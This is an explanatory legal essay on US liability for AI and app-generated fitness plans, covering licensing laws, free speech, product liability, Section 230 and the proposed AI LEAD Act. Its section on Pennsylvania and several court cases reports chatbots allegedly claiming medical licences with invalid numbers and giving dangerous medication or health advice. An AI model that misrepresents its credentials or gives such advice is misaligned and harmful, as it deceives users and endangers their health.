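The manufacturer of a dangerous product must warn consumers and either fix, withdraw or recall it. An app company could do this quickly by changing the plan on its servers and messaging everyone who had used the old one. The duty to warn would still matter after an update, because the update would not help people who were already hurt.

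Great Britain still uses its General Product Safety Regulations 2005, which predate app stores. They require companies to notify the authorities about dangerous products, but it is equally uncertain whether they apply to an app alone.

### Advice that needs a licence

American states decide who may practise medicine, physical therapy and dietetics. The boundaries vary, but a person usually needs a licence to assess someone's illness or impairment and prescribe treatment. States generally do not license personal trainers, so a trainer can write a half-marathon plan without a licence. A trainer who designs rehabilitation for a torn ligament is much closer to practising physical therapy. States differ more over diet. Some require a licence to give individual nutrition advice, while others only restrict who may call themselves dietitians.

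The woman's app stays on the fitness side of this boundary because it does not claim to treat her heart. A chatbot that told her to skip her beta blocker before long runs would be giving advice that normally requires a medical licence. It is less clear whether licensing laws written for people apply to the company behind the chatbot.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), known as AB 489, applies the state's existing limits on professional titles to developers and operators of AI systems. It also bans terms that imply a licensed human is giving the advice, whether they appear in an AI product's advertising or its functions. Licensing boards can seek court orders, and each use of a banned term is a separate violation.

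AB 489 regulates how an AI product presents itself but sets no standards for its advice. An app that calls its chatbot "Dr Anna, your physical therapist" would break the law even if its exercises were excellent. If the app renamed the chatbot "Anna, your AI running coach", it could give the woman the same impossible heart-rate target without breaking this law.

California went further in September 2026 with AB 1979, but only for healthcare providers. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) bars clinics and health facilities from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that requires a licence. It does not apply this ban to companies that sell apps directly to consumers, though it does bring some health chatbots under medical privacy law.

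Other states have concentrated on mental health. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) found that by about July, six of the year's new laws barred chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health providers. Legislators had also proposed bills covering all health professions, but none had become law in 2026.

Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, counted seven states with bans by November, including Tennessee. Tennessee's law is narrower than the others. It prohibits AI systems that claim to be qualified mental health professionals, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

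| Type of law | States | Effect on an ordinary running app |
|---|---|---|
| AI may not imply that it has a health licence or that a licensed human is giving the advice | California | Limits the titles it gives its virtual coach |
| AI may not claim to be a mental health professional | Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Tennessee | Almost none |
| AI may not provide therapy independently | Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Vermont | None, unless it also offers therapy |

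Pennsylvania is testing whether an older law, its ban on practising medicine without a licence, can also protect users. In May 2026 the Pennsylvania Department of State accused the company behind Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters, of breaking that law in its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026). According to the Shapiro Administration, the state governor's office, one of the company's chatbots had claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and given an invalid licence number. Manatt Health noted that summer that no court had yet ruled that the company broke the law.

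The statute lets the state seek an injunction without showing that anyone was hurt, so it could stop a dangerous service early, which an injury lawsuit rarely does. But the state's case relies heavily on the chatbot's false claim to be a psychiatrist, and most fitness apps make no such claim. Some other chatbots do. In *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, White (2026) obtained false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers from chatbots on five other sites.

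### Free speech and licensing

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how far states can restrict advice. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court considered a Colorado law that barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who used only conversation, argued that the law violated her freedom of speech.

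The Court ruled for her by eight votes to one on 31 March 2026. It held that the law, as applied to her, discriminated by viewpoint, because it let her support a client's identity but not help the client try to change it. The lower courts should therefore have applied a much stricter test, and the Court sent the case back to them. Few laws pass strict scrutiny, which requires a state to prove that its restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

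Colorado argued that it was regulating treatment, with only an incidental effect on speech. The majority replied that speech does not become conduct just because a state calls it a "treatment". A company could use this reasoning to defend a rehabilitation chatbot that only gives advice. The company could also argue that the exercises are legal, just as the majority noted that Chiles's clients could lawfully take the steps she discussed with them.

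A state could reasonably answer that a law requiring a physical therapist to approve every rehabilitation plan would restrict speech on a subject without favouring one opinion about exercise over another. In a concurring opinion, Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote that a law of this kind "would raise a different and more difficult question". The majority also observed that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications rather than a professional's point of view.

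Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, thought that states should have more freedom to regulate what professionals tell patients as part of their care. In her view, patients need competent medical advice, not a debate. This is a strong point about exercise too, because a runner with a heart condition wants a reliable figure for her maximum heart rate rather than a range of opinions.

A Florida case is closer to what fitness apps do. The state fined Heather Del Castillo, a health coach, for giving paid individual diet advice without a dietetics licence. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the licensing law because it regulated professional conduct and affected her speech only incidentally. *Chiles* makes that reasoning harder to defend, though Florida could still argue that its law concerned her qualifications. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026)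 predicts that *Chiles* will affect challenges to other laws on medical practice.

AB 489 is easier to defend than a licence requirement for plans, because the Court still allows laws against fraud. When companies sell something, states can also generally require them to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, such as that no professional has reviewed a plan. Rules that let the woman know who or what wrote her plan are therefore more likely to survive in court than a rule requiring a professional to check it. This assumes that a program's output counts as protected speech, which courts have not settled.

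### App stores

Apple and Google can remove an app without going to court, so they may be able to act faster than any regulator. Apple's review guidelines allow it to reject apps that risk physical harm. The guidelines also require developers to disclose the data and methods behind claims about the accuracy of health measurements, and they ban apps that claim to measure blood pressure using only the phone's sensors, which would exclude Aura's product. Google Play requires developers to declare their apps' health features and prohibits misleading or potentially harmful ones.

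These rules work better against false measurements than against unsuitable plans. A reviewer can check whether an app claims to read blood pressure with a camera. To find the fault in the woman's plan, the reviewer would have to pose as a 52-year-old on a beta blocker and know that the target was wrong. Even then, an LLM might give the next user a different plan. People can also use a chatbot in a web browser, where no app store reviews it.

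The app stores could still help by requiring every app that sets heart-rate targets to ask about heart medication. Reviewers could check this in minutes. However, both companies that run the stores sell their own fitness services, so they would be writing safety rules for their competitors as well as themselves.

### Who would notice a cluster of injuries?

In the United States, the maker of an ordinary fitness app has no clear duty to report injuries. Injured runners can complain to the FTC, which puts complaints in a database that more than 2,000 law enforcement agencies can use. They can also report a dangerous product on the CPSC's public website, SaferProducts.gov. But a runner with a sore shin is more likely to blame her shoes or herself, and may never think to report the app.

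Clinicians see the injuries but not the number of people using each plan. If the 3,200 extra injuries a month in the earlier example were spread evenly over 10,000 clinics, each clinic would see about one every three months, too few for any single therapist to notice a pattern. Therapists did notice a pattern among Runna users, perhaps because those users are concentrated in certain places.

The company has the best data for finding a cluster of injuries. It could compare how often similar users reported pain or suddenly stopped running on plans with and without a large jump in training. But American law does not require the company to look for clusters, and an injured user's lawyer could later demand the results, which gives a cautious company a reason not to investigate.

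Lawsuits can also reveal harm. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit by a man who alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs. But a suit like this publicises one serious case, usually long after the event, and few runners would sue over a fracture that healed in two months.

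## Does American law treat a generated plan as a product, a service or speech?

American courts have not settled whether a generated plan is a product, a service or speech. For decades they have refused to treat the advice in a book as a product, and a training plan looks a lot like advice. More recently, some courts have allowed claims about software to proceed when the complaint concerns how the software works rather than the ideas it conveys. An injured runner's lawyer will therefore argue that badly designed software produced her plan, while the company's lawyer will argue that the plan is information. The answer may also vary by state, because product liability is mostly state law.

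### What depends on the label

If the app is a product, the runner can sue under strict product liability. Courts justify this form of liability on the theory that businesses can bear the cost of accidents better than the people they injure.

If the app is a service, an injured user has to prove negligence, as she would against a human personal trainer. According to *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI* (McCarty, 2026), software sold as a service has typically been less exposed to liability than products. Many training apps fit this description because the user pays a subscription and the company's servers work out the plan.

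Speech is the worst label for her, because the First Amendment may then limit or block her claim even if the company was careless.

The legal difference between a product and a service is smaller than it sounds, because in many states a person who claims that a product was badly designed must show that a safer design was practical, which is close to proving carelessness. But treating a plan as a product can let an injured user sue more companies, because a firm that supplies a defective component can also be liable. If a running app used another company's LLM, she might have a claim against that company.

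### Books that injured their readers

The leading case on published advice is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms that were safe to eat. After eating them, both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, alleging that the book contained misleading information about the deadliest species.

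The court rejected the product claim. It distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas and expression, which are not. It reasoned that strict liability could discourage people from sharing ideas, and that this would harm society more than slowing the development of a new tyre or power tool.

The mushroom hunters proposed a narrower rule that would cover only books of instructions for dangerous physical activities. The court thought this distinction would be unworkable. It refused to draw a line that would exempt books on "How To Live A Good Life" from strict liability but not books on "How To Exercise Properly", an example that helps fitness companies.

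The negligence claim also failed, because the court held that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of its books. That holding helps an app maker much less, because Putnam had neither written nor edited the encyclopedia and had bought finished copies from a British publisher, whereas a company whose software generates a plan is closer to an author. The court also accepted that a publisher can take on a duty to check, citing a case against *Good Housekeeping*, which had examined a product and given it the magazine's seal of guarantee.

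Courts have treated diet books the same way. In *Smith v. Linn* (1989), a Pennsylvania appeals court held that *The Last Chance Diet* was not a product and that its publisher was not liable for the death of a reader from complications of the diet. The state's supreme court affirmed the decision.

*Gorran v. Atkins Nutritionals* (2006) involved a company that sold food as well as advice. Jody Gorran followed the low-carbohydrate Atkins diet, and his cholesterol rose sharply. Doctors later opened a blocked artery in his heart. A federal judge in New York dismissed his suit, holding that the diet's ideas were not a product and that the foods were no more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. The judge also held that the First Amendment fully protected the book, even though the company used the diet to sell its foods. A higher court affirmed the decision in 2008. A company that sells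 both a watch and a training plan could make the same First Amendment argument.

However, the reasoning in some of these cases fits an app badly. In *Walter v. Bauer* (1981), a New York court rejected a claim by a student hurt during a science project from a textbook. As the Ninth Circuit later summarised it, the intended use of a book is reading, and reading had not injured the student. But the intended use of a running app is running, and the app may tell the user through her headphones when to speed up and record whether she did.

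### Why a flight chart is a product

Courts have reached the opposite result for aeronautical charts, which pilots use to navigate and land. Several of these cases involved Jeppesen, a large chart publisher.

*Aetna Casualty & Surety v. Jeppesen* (1981) arose from a crash near Las Vegas that killed everyone on board. The words and figures on the approach chart were correct, but its drawings of the approach from above and from the side seemed to have the same scale, although one covered 15 miles and the other three. The Ninth Circuit agreed that the chart was a defective product because of how it presented accurate information.

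Four years later, in *Brocklesby v. United States*, the same court upheld Jeppesen's liability for a chart that accurately showed a faulty landing procedure designed by the government. Jeppesen had turned the procedure into a graphic tool and sold it, so it could not escape liability by blaming the government.

In *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit called charts "highly technical tools" and compared them to a compass, which can injure its owner simply by pointing the wrong way and leading them over a cliff. The court described a book about how to use a compass, by contrast, as "pure thought and expression". It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be another good comparison to a chart.

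That remark about software was not necessary to the decision, so it does not bind later courts. But because of it, both sides in a dispute over an exercise app can cite *Winter* for support.

In another chart case, *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), the federal appeals court in New York accepted that data supplied under an individually tailored arrangement might not be a product, but held that Jeppesen's charts were products because it mass-produced them. The company behind a generated plan tailors it to one runner but uses the same program for everyone, so a fault in the program affects every user with similar answers. The shared program seems more important than the tailoring, because strict liability is meant to make a company pay for faults that it repeats on a large scale.

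### A risk score and a speed filter

In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the developer of software that gives guidance was not held liable. New Jersey judges used a charitable foundation's risk-assessment algorithm to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. A court released a man who killed June Rodgers's son days later, and she sued the foundation under the state's product liability law.

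A federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the algorithm was not a product because the foundation did not distribute it commercially and it was neither a physical object nor much like one. The court added that information, guidance and recommendations are not products, and that strict liability for them would raise serious First Amendment problems.

*Rodgers* is an obstacle for an injured runner because a running app also produces guidance from a person's data. But it is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the opinion is non-precedential and the facts differ. An app company sells its software to the public, which the foundation did not do. A judge also made the release decision in *Rodgers*, whereas a running app gives its guidance directly to the user.

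*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) reached the opposite result on a different question. Three young men died in Wisconsin when their car hit a tree after reaching 123 miles per hour. Shortly before the crash, one had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Many users believed Snapchat would reward them for exceeding 100 miles per hour. The parents sued Snap, which owns Snapchat, for negligent design.

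The Ninth Circuit allowed the suit to continue because Snap had a duty to design a reasonably safe product and the parents' complaint did not depend on the content of any message. The claim was for negligence, so the court did not have to decide whether an app is a product for strict liability. But later plaintiffs could follow *Lemmon* by basing their complaints on a feature that the company built.

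### Chatbots in court

Megan Garcia used that method to sue Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of her claims to proceed.

According to *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026), Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the app's failure to confirm users' ages. She accepted that the conversations might have caused the harm, but reasoned that the defects had made those conversations possible. She also allowed a product claim against Google, which had allegedly supplied components.

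This is the most useful ruling for an injured runner, because a missing medication question resembles a missing age check. But Conway is a trial judge, so other courts don't have to follow her ruling, and at that stage of the case she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. In July 2025 she denied the companies' request for an early appeal. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026 on largely undisclosed terms, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

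OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product", Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. In one of them, Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the attack, alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. A court could dismiss such a suit because a criminal chose to misuse the information. That reason would not apply to a runner injured while doing exactly what her app told her to do.

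One claim concerns a medication schedule, which is closer to a training plan. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a timetable for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A timetable meant for one person is hard to compare with an encyclopedia. But the alleged harm also came from the content of the advice, which Conway left outside product liability. The parents may do better to argue that the system should have refused to write any schedule without a doctor.

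Other cases could produce rulings soon. Courts in California have consolidated product liability suits against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Rinkerman lists strict liability for defective design and failure to warn among the state's claims. Eight more state attorneys general filed coordinated suits in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

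Some early wins for plaintiffs do not concern the product question. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and himself, but Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) shows that the ruling depended on the suit's overlap with cases in state courts.

### The half-marathon plan, described two ways

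The plan gave the woman on a beta blocker a heart-rate target of 136 beats per minute, though her true maximum was 130, and increased her long run from 8 km to 11 km. Each side can describe these faults in its own terms.

| Fault | The company's description | Her lawyer's description |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachable heart-rate target | A common formula that any book may print | A calculator that gives wrong results for people on some heart drugs |
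| Jump in distance | An opinion about how to train | A scheduler with no limit on increases |
| No question about medication | A topic that the advice does not cover | A form without a field that the calculation needs |

The company has a good reply to the design argument, which is that a lawyer can reword almost any bad advice as a design defect. The mushroom encyclopedia in *Winter*, for example, could be called defective because it had no step that made readers rule out the deadly species. The plaintiffs in that case also argued that the publisher should have added a warning, but the court had just rejected a similar duty and refused to create it "by renaming it". A judge might see the argument about the missing question as the same kind of renaming.

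But the app applies the formula for the user, which a book cannot do. A book that prints "220 minus age" leaves the reader to do the calculation, and she may read about beta blockers on the next page. The app takes her age, calculates the result and displays it during a run, with a notice that she is below target. The company could fix the fault without withdrawing any idea about training.

The company might also argue that its software worked as intended because it correctly calculated 168 from her age. *Brocklesby* is a good answer to that, because Jeppesen's chart was also accurate, but the procedure it showed was faulty. The app is meant to give the user a suitable target, and correct arithmetic does not do that if the formula does not suit her.

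The heart-rate target is therefore her best product claim, because it is a technical reading like a compass bearing. The jump in distance is a harder claim because many ordinary schedules contain similar jumps, so the company can more plausibly call the 11 km run an opinion. Her lawyer would do better to challenge the lack of any cap than to dispute that week's distance.

An LLM makes the distinction harder to apply. In a template app, an engineer can point to the rule that sets the long run. In a general chatbot, the developer's training choices are hard to separate from the words of the plan, because the system works by producing words. If the woman had asked a chatbot for a plan and received a page of text, a court could treat it as something close to a book written for one reader. She could still point to design choices outside the text, such as a missing check for health conditions,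 but her product claim would be weaker than one against an app that sets and monitors a target.

Even if a court decides that the plan is not a product at all, an injured user can still sue for negligence. Her case depends more on whether the court treats the plan as protected speech than on whether it calls the plan a product.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for content that others supply. A service cannot be treated as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The law defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

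A training platform can use this protection if an independent coach uploads a dangerous plan and the platform only displays it. But when the company's own software writes the plan, the company is at least partly responsible for creating it, so the information does not come only from somebody else. The wording of the statute strongly favours the injured user on this point.

Legal commentators mostly agree that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. The law professor Eugene Volokh discusses why in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), and lawyers writing in the National Law Review think the defence is highly unlikely to succeed for AI companies. Justice Gorsuch also suggested during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated text, although his remark was not a ruling.

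Companies may still invoke Section 230. OpenAI did so in its answer to a suit over a 16-year-old's suicide, according to AllMind's *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. A company could argue that an LLM only rearranges text that other people wrote, or that the user supplied the details the answer depends on.

Neither argument works well for the woman's plan. In a 2008 case about the housing site Roommates.com, the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses its protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Her correct age was harmless information, but the company's software turned it into a target her heart could not reach. The argument for protection would be stronger if a chatbot found a plan on a running club's website and quoted it word for word.

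Social media companies can argue that other people's content caused the harm, a defense that isn't available to an app that writes its own plans. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta is asking a judge to overturn a verdict on the ground that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content.

Even where Section 230 applies, it may now help companies less. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the section is a defence to liability rather than an immunity from being sued. A company whose Section 230 defence is rejected must therefore usually wait until the end of the case to appeal, whereas it could generally appeal the denial of an immunity at once. Masnick and Beadon criticise the ruling in *section 230*, a page of posts on the blog Techdirt, because they see ending weak lawsuits early as the law's main benefit.

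### Free speech as a defence

The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle than Section 230, because it can protect a company's own words. Character Technologies relied on it in *Garcia*. In its motion to dismiss, quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company compared the suit to earlier failed claims about music, films, television and video games.

Conway held that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. If other courts follow her, a fitness company could defend itself by invoking the rights of runners who want its plans, including in a lawsuit by a runner injured by one of them.

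There are good arguments for protecting the output as speech. People use chatbots to get information and ideas, and their interest in receiving these does not depend on whether a human wrote each sentence. A company that faced liability for every sentence might also make its chatbot refuse ordinary questions about exercise, or attach so many warnings that users stopped reading them. The court in *Winter* feared a similar effect on authors.

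But even if the output is speech, the company may be liable for it. Doctors have long faced malpractice suits over bad advice given only in words. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court distinguished investment newsletters written for the general public from advice fitted to a client's needs, and held that the newsletter's publisher did not have to register as an adviser. The Court was interpreting a statute, but the distinction is useful here. A marathon schedule in a magazine is like the newsletter, but the woman's plan used her age, resting heart rate and recent runs, so the company has a weaker claim to the protection courts give general publications.

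A recent defamation case also shows that chatbot text can lead to liability. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue his suit against Google over false accusations its chatbot allegedly made about him. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), she applied ordinary defamation precedents and left new questions about AI for later. The case is of limited help to a runner, because defamation law has always dealt with harmful words, and courts have been much less willing to award damages for bodily injuries caused by published advice.

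The free-speech defence should be weakest against a narrow claim that the company carelessly left out a safety check, because requiring a question about medication would not stop anyone from expressing a view about exercise. The defence would be much stronger if the woman sued in strict liability over the advice to run 11 km, because a company could then be liable for a reasonable opinion it had carefully checked.

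### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. The bill would make every AI system a product under the law and let injured people sue developers in federal court.

The bill defines AI broadly, including software that makes recommendations using any computational method, "whether dynamic or static", so it would probably cover a template-based running app as well as an LLM. The bill also counts training, testing and the choice of training data as part of a product's design. This would make it easier to bring a design claim over a chatbot, whose words are hard to separate from its program.

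A developer could be liable on any of four grounds:

- It failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
- It failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings.
- The system did not match an express promise about it.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use, however careful the developer had been.

On the first ground, the woman would have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk, unless the existing design was "manifestly unreasonable". An obvious alternative would be to ask about medication. The bill does not clearly apply this requirement to the last ground, strict liability, so courts would have to decide whether she could avoid it by suing on that ground.

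Her claim about warnings would be stronger for some risks than for others. A developer would not have to warn about risks that are open and obvious to an ordinary user. The company could argue that anyone can see an 11 km run on the calendar, but it would struggle to argue that an ordinary user would know how a beta blocker affects a formula.

Developers could not use their terms of service to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability. A user would have four years to sue from when she discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. This would help runners who first attribute an injury to something else, such as their shoes. The Act would override state laws only where they conflicted with it, and states could give users stronger protection.

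The Act would also apply to injuries that happened before it became law, if the user sued afterwards. *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*, from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, warns that this could raise concerns about fairness and due process, because a company would face rules that did not exist when it designed its app.

The bill would set up these rules "without implicating expressive speech", according to its findings. Congress can classify software as a product, but that classification cannot remove constitutional protection. Companies would still raise First Amendment defenses, especially against strict liability for the content of advice.

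The bill is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan proposed a separate bill in October 2026, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A rule for third parties might do little to help users hurt by an exercise app they chose to use.

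## What duty of care does an app maker owe an injured user?

No American court has decided how much care an app maker owes users who follow its generated plans. The closest cases concern human trainers, and the legal standard varies by state. In New York, a client can sue a trainer for carelessly setting an unsuitable exercise, while in California she usually has to show that the trainer was reckless. An app maker probably owes its users some duty of care, because it designs the plan and expects people to follow it. But a California court might still require an injured user to show that the app maker was reckless.

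### What trainers and gyms owe their clients

The California Supreme Court set the basic limit on the duty of care in sport in *Knight v. Jewett* (1992). Kendra Knight was playing touch football at a Super Bowl party when Michael Jewett knocked her over and stepped on her hand. Several operations failed, and she lost a finger. The court held that players must not injure each other intentionally or act so recklessly that their conduct falls outside the ordinary range of the sport. They are not liable for ordinary carelessness, because the fear of lawsuits would discourage people from playing hard.

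The lead opinion added that the duty depends on the defendant's role. A ski resort doesn't have to remove the bumps from its slopes, because they are part of skiing, but it must keep its tow ropes in working order. A business must not add to the risks that come with an activity.

In *Kahn v. East Side Union High School District* (2003), the court applied similar reasoning to coaches. Olivia Kahn, a 14-year-old swimmer, broke her neck practising a dive into a shallow pool before a race. She said her coach had never taught her to dive safely in shallow water, had promised she wouldn't have to, and then threatened to drop her from the team if she refused. The court held that a coach is liable only for injuring a student intentionally or recklessly, since a coach's job includes pushing athletes beyond what they can already do. It let Kahn's case continue because a jury could find her coach had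 been reckless.

A California appeals court extended this rule to personal trainers in *Rostai v. Neste Enterprises* (2006). Masood Rostai, who was overweight and inactive, had a heart attack near the end of his first session with a gym's trainer. He had been tired, short of breath and sweating heavily during the session. He argued that the trainer should have assessed his health, especially his risk of heart disease, before working him so hard. The court ruled for the gym because it thought the trainer had at most misjudged Rostai's fitness and mistaken the signs of a heart attack for those of a hard workout, which was not reckless.

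California courts impose a stricter duty on businesses that organise races. In *Saffro v. Elite Racing* (2002), a marathon runner became gravely ill from low blood sodium and alleged that the organiser had not supplied enough water and sports drinks. An appeals court held that an organiser must take reasonable steps to minimise the risks without changing the nature of the sport. Another court applied the same duty in *Hass v. RhodyCo Productions* (2018), after a man's heart stopped at the end of a San Francisco half-marathon.

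New York courts have been more willing to let clients sue trainers for ordinary carelessness. In *Corrigan v. Musclemakers* (1999), a trainer put a 49-year-old woman who had never used a treadmill on one moving at 3.5 miles per hour, and left without explaining how to slow or stop it. The belt threw her off and she broke her ankle. In *Levy v. Town Sports International* (2012), a trainer who knew that a woman had osteoporosis, which weakens bones, had her jump on an unstable half-ball, and she fell. Appeals courts held that both women's claims could go to trial. In *Layden v. Plante* (2012), another New York court let a woman with a history of back trouble sue the trainer who designed her weightlifting routine.

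In 2005 Makimba Mimms developed rhabdomyolysis after a CrossFit workout at a gym in Manassas, Virginia. In this condition, damaged muscle releases proteins into the blood that can harm the kidneys. He sued, and in 2008 a jury awarded him $300,000 (*Mimms v. Ruthless Training Concepts*). The verdict shows that a trainer can lose such a suit, but it does not bind other courts. Because juries do not give reasons, it also does not show which precaution the law required.

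### Does personalising a plan create a duty?

Under general American negligence law, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has to take reasonable care. Courts make exceptions, but the exception for publishers in *Winter* doesn't suit app makers well, because their own software writes the plan.

A rule on false information may help an injured user too. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a person who carelessly gives false information can be liable if someone reasonably relies on it and gets hurt. The California Supreme Court adopted this rule in 1997, in a case about misleading references for a school employee. An app gives false information if it tells a woman whose heart rate cannot exceed 130 beats per minute that her target is 136, but it is harder to call an 11 km run on a calendar false.

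Personalisation strengthens both arguments, though neither depends on it. It makes reliance more reasonable, because a user who has entered her details will assume that the company used them to choose a suitable plan. It also makes her injury easier to foresee. In *Levy*, the trainer's knowledge of his client's osteoporosis was central to the case against him. The maker of an app that records osteoporosis and then schedules jumps would be in a similar position, as would the maker of the chatbot that included heavy lifting in a plan for a patient with a damaged retina.

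If a company owes more care to users whose health conditions it knows about, it has a reason not to ask about them. A court could remove that reason by treating the failure to ask as careless in itself, at least where the answer would change the plan. That would be harder in California because of *Rostai*, where the court did not hold a trainer liable for skipping a health assessment.

Chatbot companies have denied owing any duty. When Megan Garcia sued over her son's suicide, Character Technologies argued that she had not alleged "a cognizable legal duty", according to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*. Judge Conway let the negligence claims proceed, reasoning that by releasing the app, the company had created a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control. In a suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues more narrowly that it could not have known what the gunman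 planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The maker of a training app cannot make the same argument about an injured runner, because its app planned the run.

In California, the outcome may depend on whether the court thinks an app is more like a coach or a race organiser. The company would call itself a coach and rely on *Kahn* and *Rostai*. It could argue that a training plan has to push people to be useful, and that fear of lawsuits would lead companies to sell plans too gentle to prepare people for a race. The runner's lawyer would compare the company with the race organiser in *Saffro*, which had to reduce risks where it could without changing the sport. An app could ask users about heart medication without changing the sport of running.

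The app company seems more like an organiser than a coach when it sets the heart-rate target. A coach in a live session has to judge quickly whether a client is struggling or merely complaining, and the law gives coaches some room for error. An app company chooses its formula months in advance and can test it on made-up users. An impossible target also doesn't usefully challenge an athlete. Prescribing the longer run is much closer to ordinary coaching, so *Kahn* is a greater obstacle to that part of the woman's claim. A California judge might still follow *Rostai* on both points, and she would then need evidence of recklessness, such as internal data showing that the company knew its plans were injuring people and did nothing.

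### A reasonable software company or a competent trainer?

Once there is a duty, a court has to decide whether to compare the company's conduct with that of a reasonable software company, which tests its product, watches for faults and corrects them, or with that of a competent trainer, who knows that beta blockers slow the heart.

The choice matters most when a system is usually good but occasionally makes a terrible mistake. Suppose an LLM writes one dangerous plan in 100,000, while human trainers write one in 1,000. A court that examined the company's testing might find that it had taken reasonable care, while a court that examined only the dangerous plan might find that no competent trainer would have written it. The law doesn't excuse a trainer's careless plan just because the previous 999 were fine.

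American courts have generally refused to recognise "computer malpractice", a separate professional standard for programmers. A federal court in New Jersey rejected the idea in 1979, in a dispute over a faulty business computer system. Most such cases were about lost money, so they are a weak guide to cases about bodily injury, but they make it likely that a court would start with the ordinary standard of reasonable care.

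An app company can't ignore what trainers know. Under the Restatement, people who offer a skilled service must have the skill normal in that trade, unless they say they have more or less. A company that sells "coaching" and advertises that qualified coaches design its plans invites comparison with a qualified coach. A company that tells users not to rely on its general chatbot for training has a better case for a lower standard. It would be most sensible to judge the content of a plan by a trainer's knowledge, and the testing and monitoring of the system that produces it by a good software company's practice.

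Industry custom is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't settle the question, so a company could still be negligent for not asking about medication even if none of its competitors asks. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug owners supplied radios. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

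The trainer's standard is also hard to apply, because experts may disagree about what a competent trainer would do, as the specialists who rated Gemini's plans did. Published screening guidance gives a court a firmer standard.

### What screening would have told the app

The American College of Sports Medicine (ACSM) revised its screening guidance in 2015, partly because the old rules sent too many people to doctors. The current method considers three things:

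- whether the person already exercises regularly, meaning at least 30 minutes of moderate activity on three days a week for the past three months
- whether they have symptoms or known cardiovascular, metabolic or kidney disease
- how hard they want to exercise

People with symptoms, such as chest pain on exertion, should stop exercising and get medical clearance. Regular exercisers with known disease but no symptoms may continue moderate exercise, but should exercise vigorously only if they have had clearance within the past year. People with neither disease nor symptoms need no clearance.

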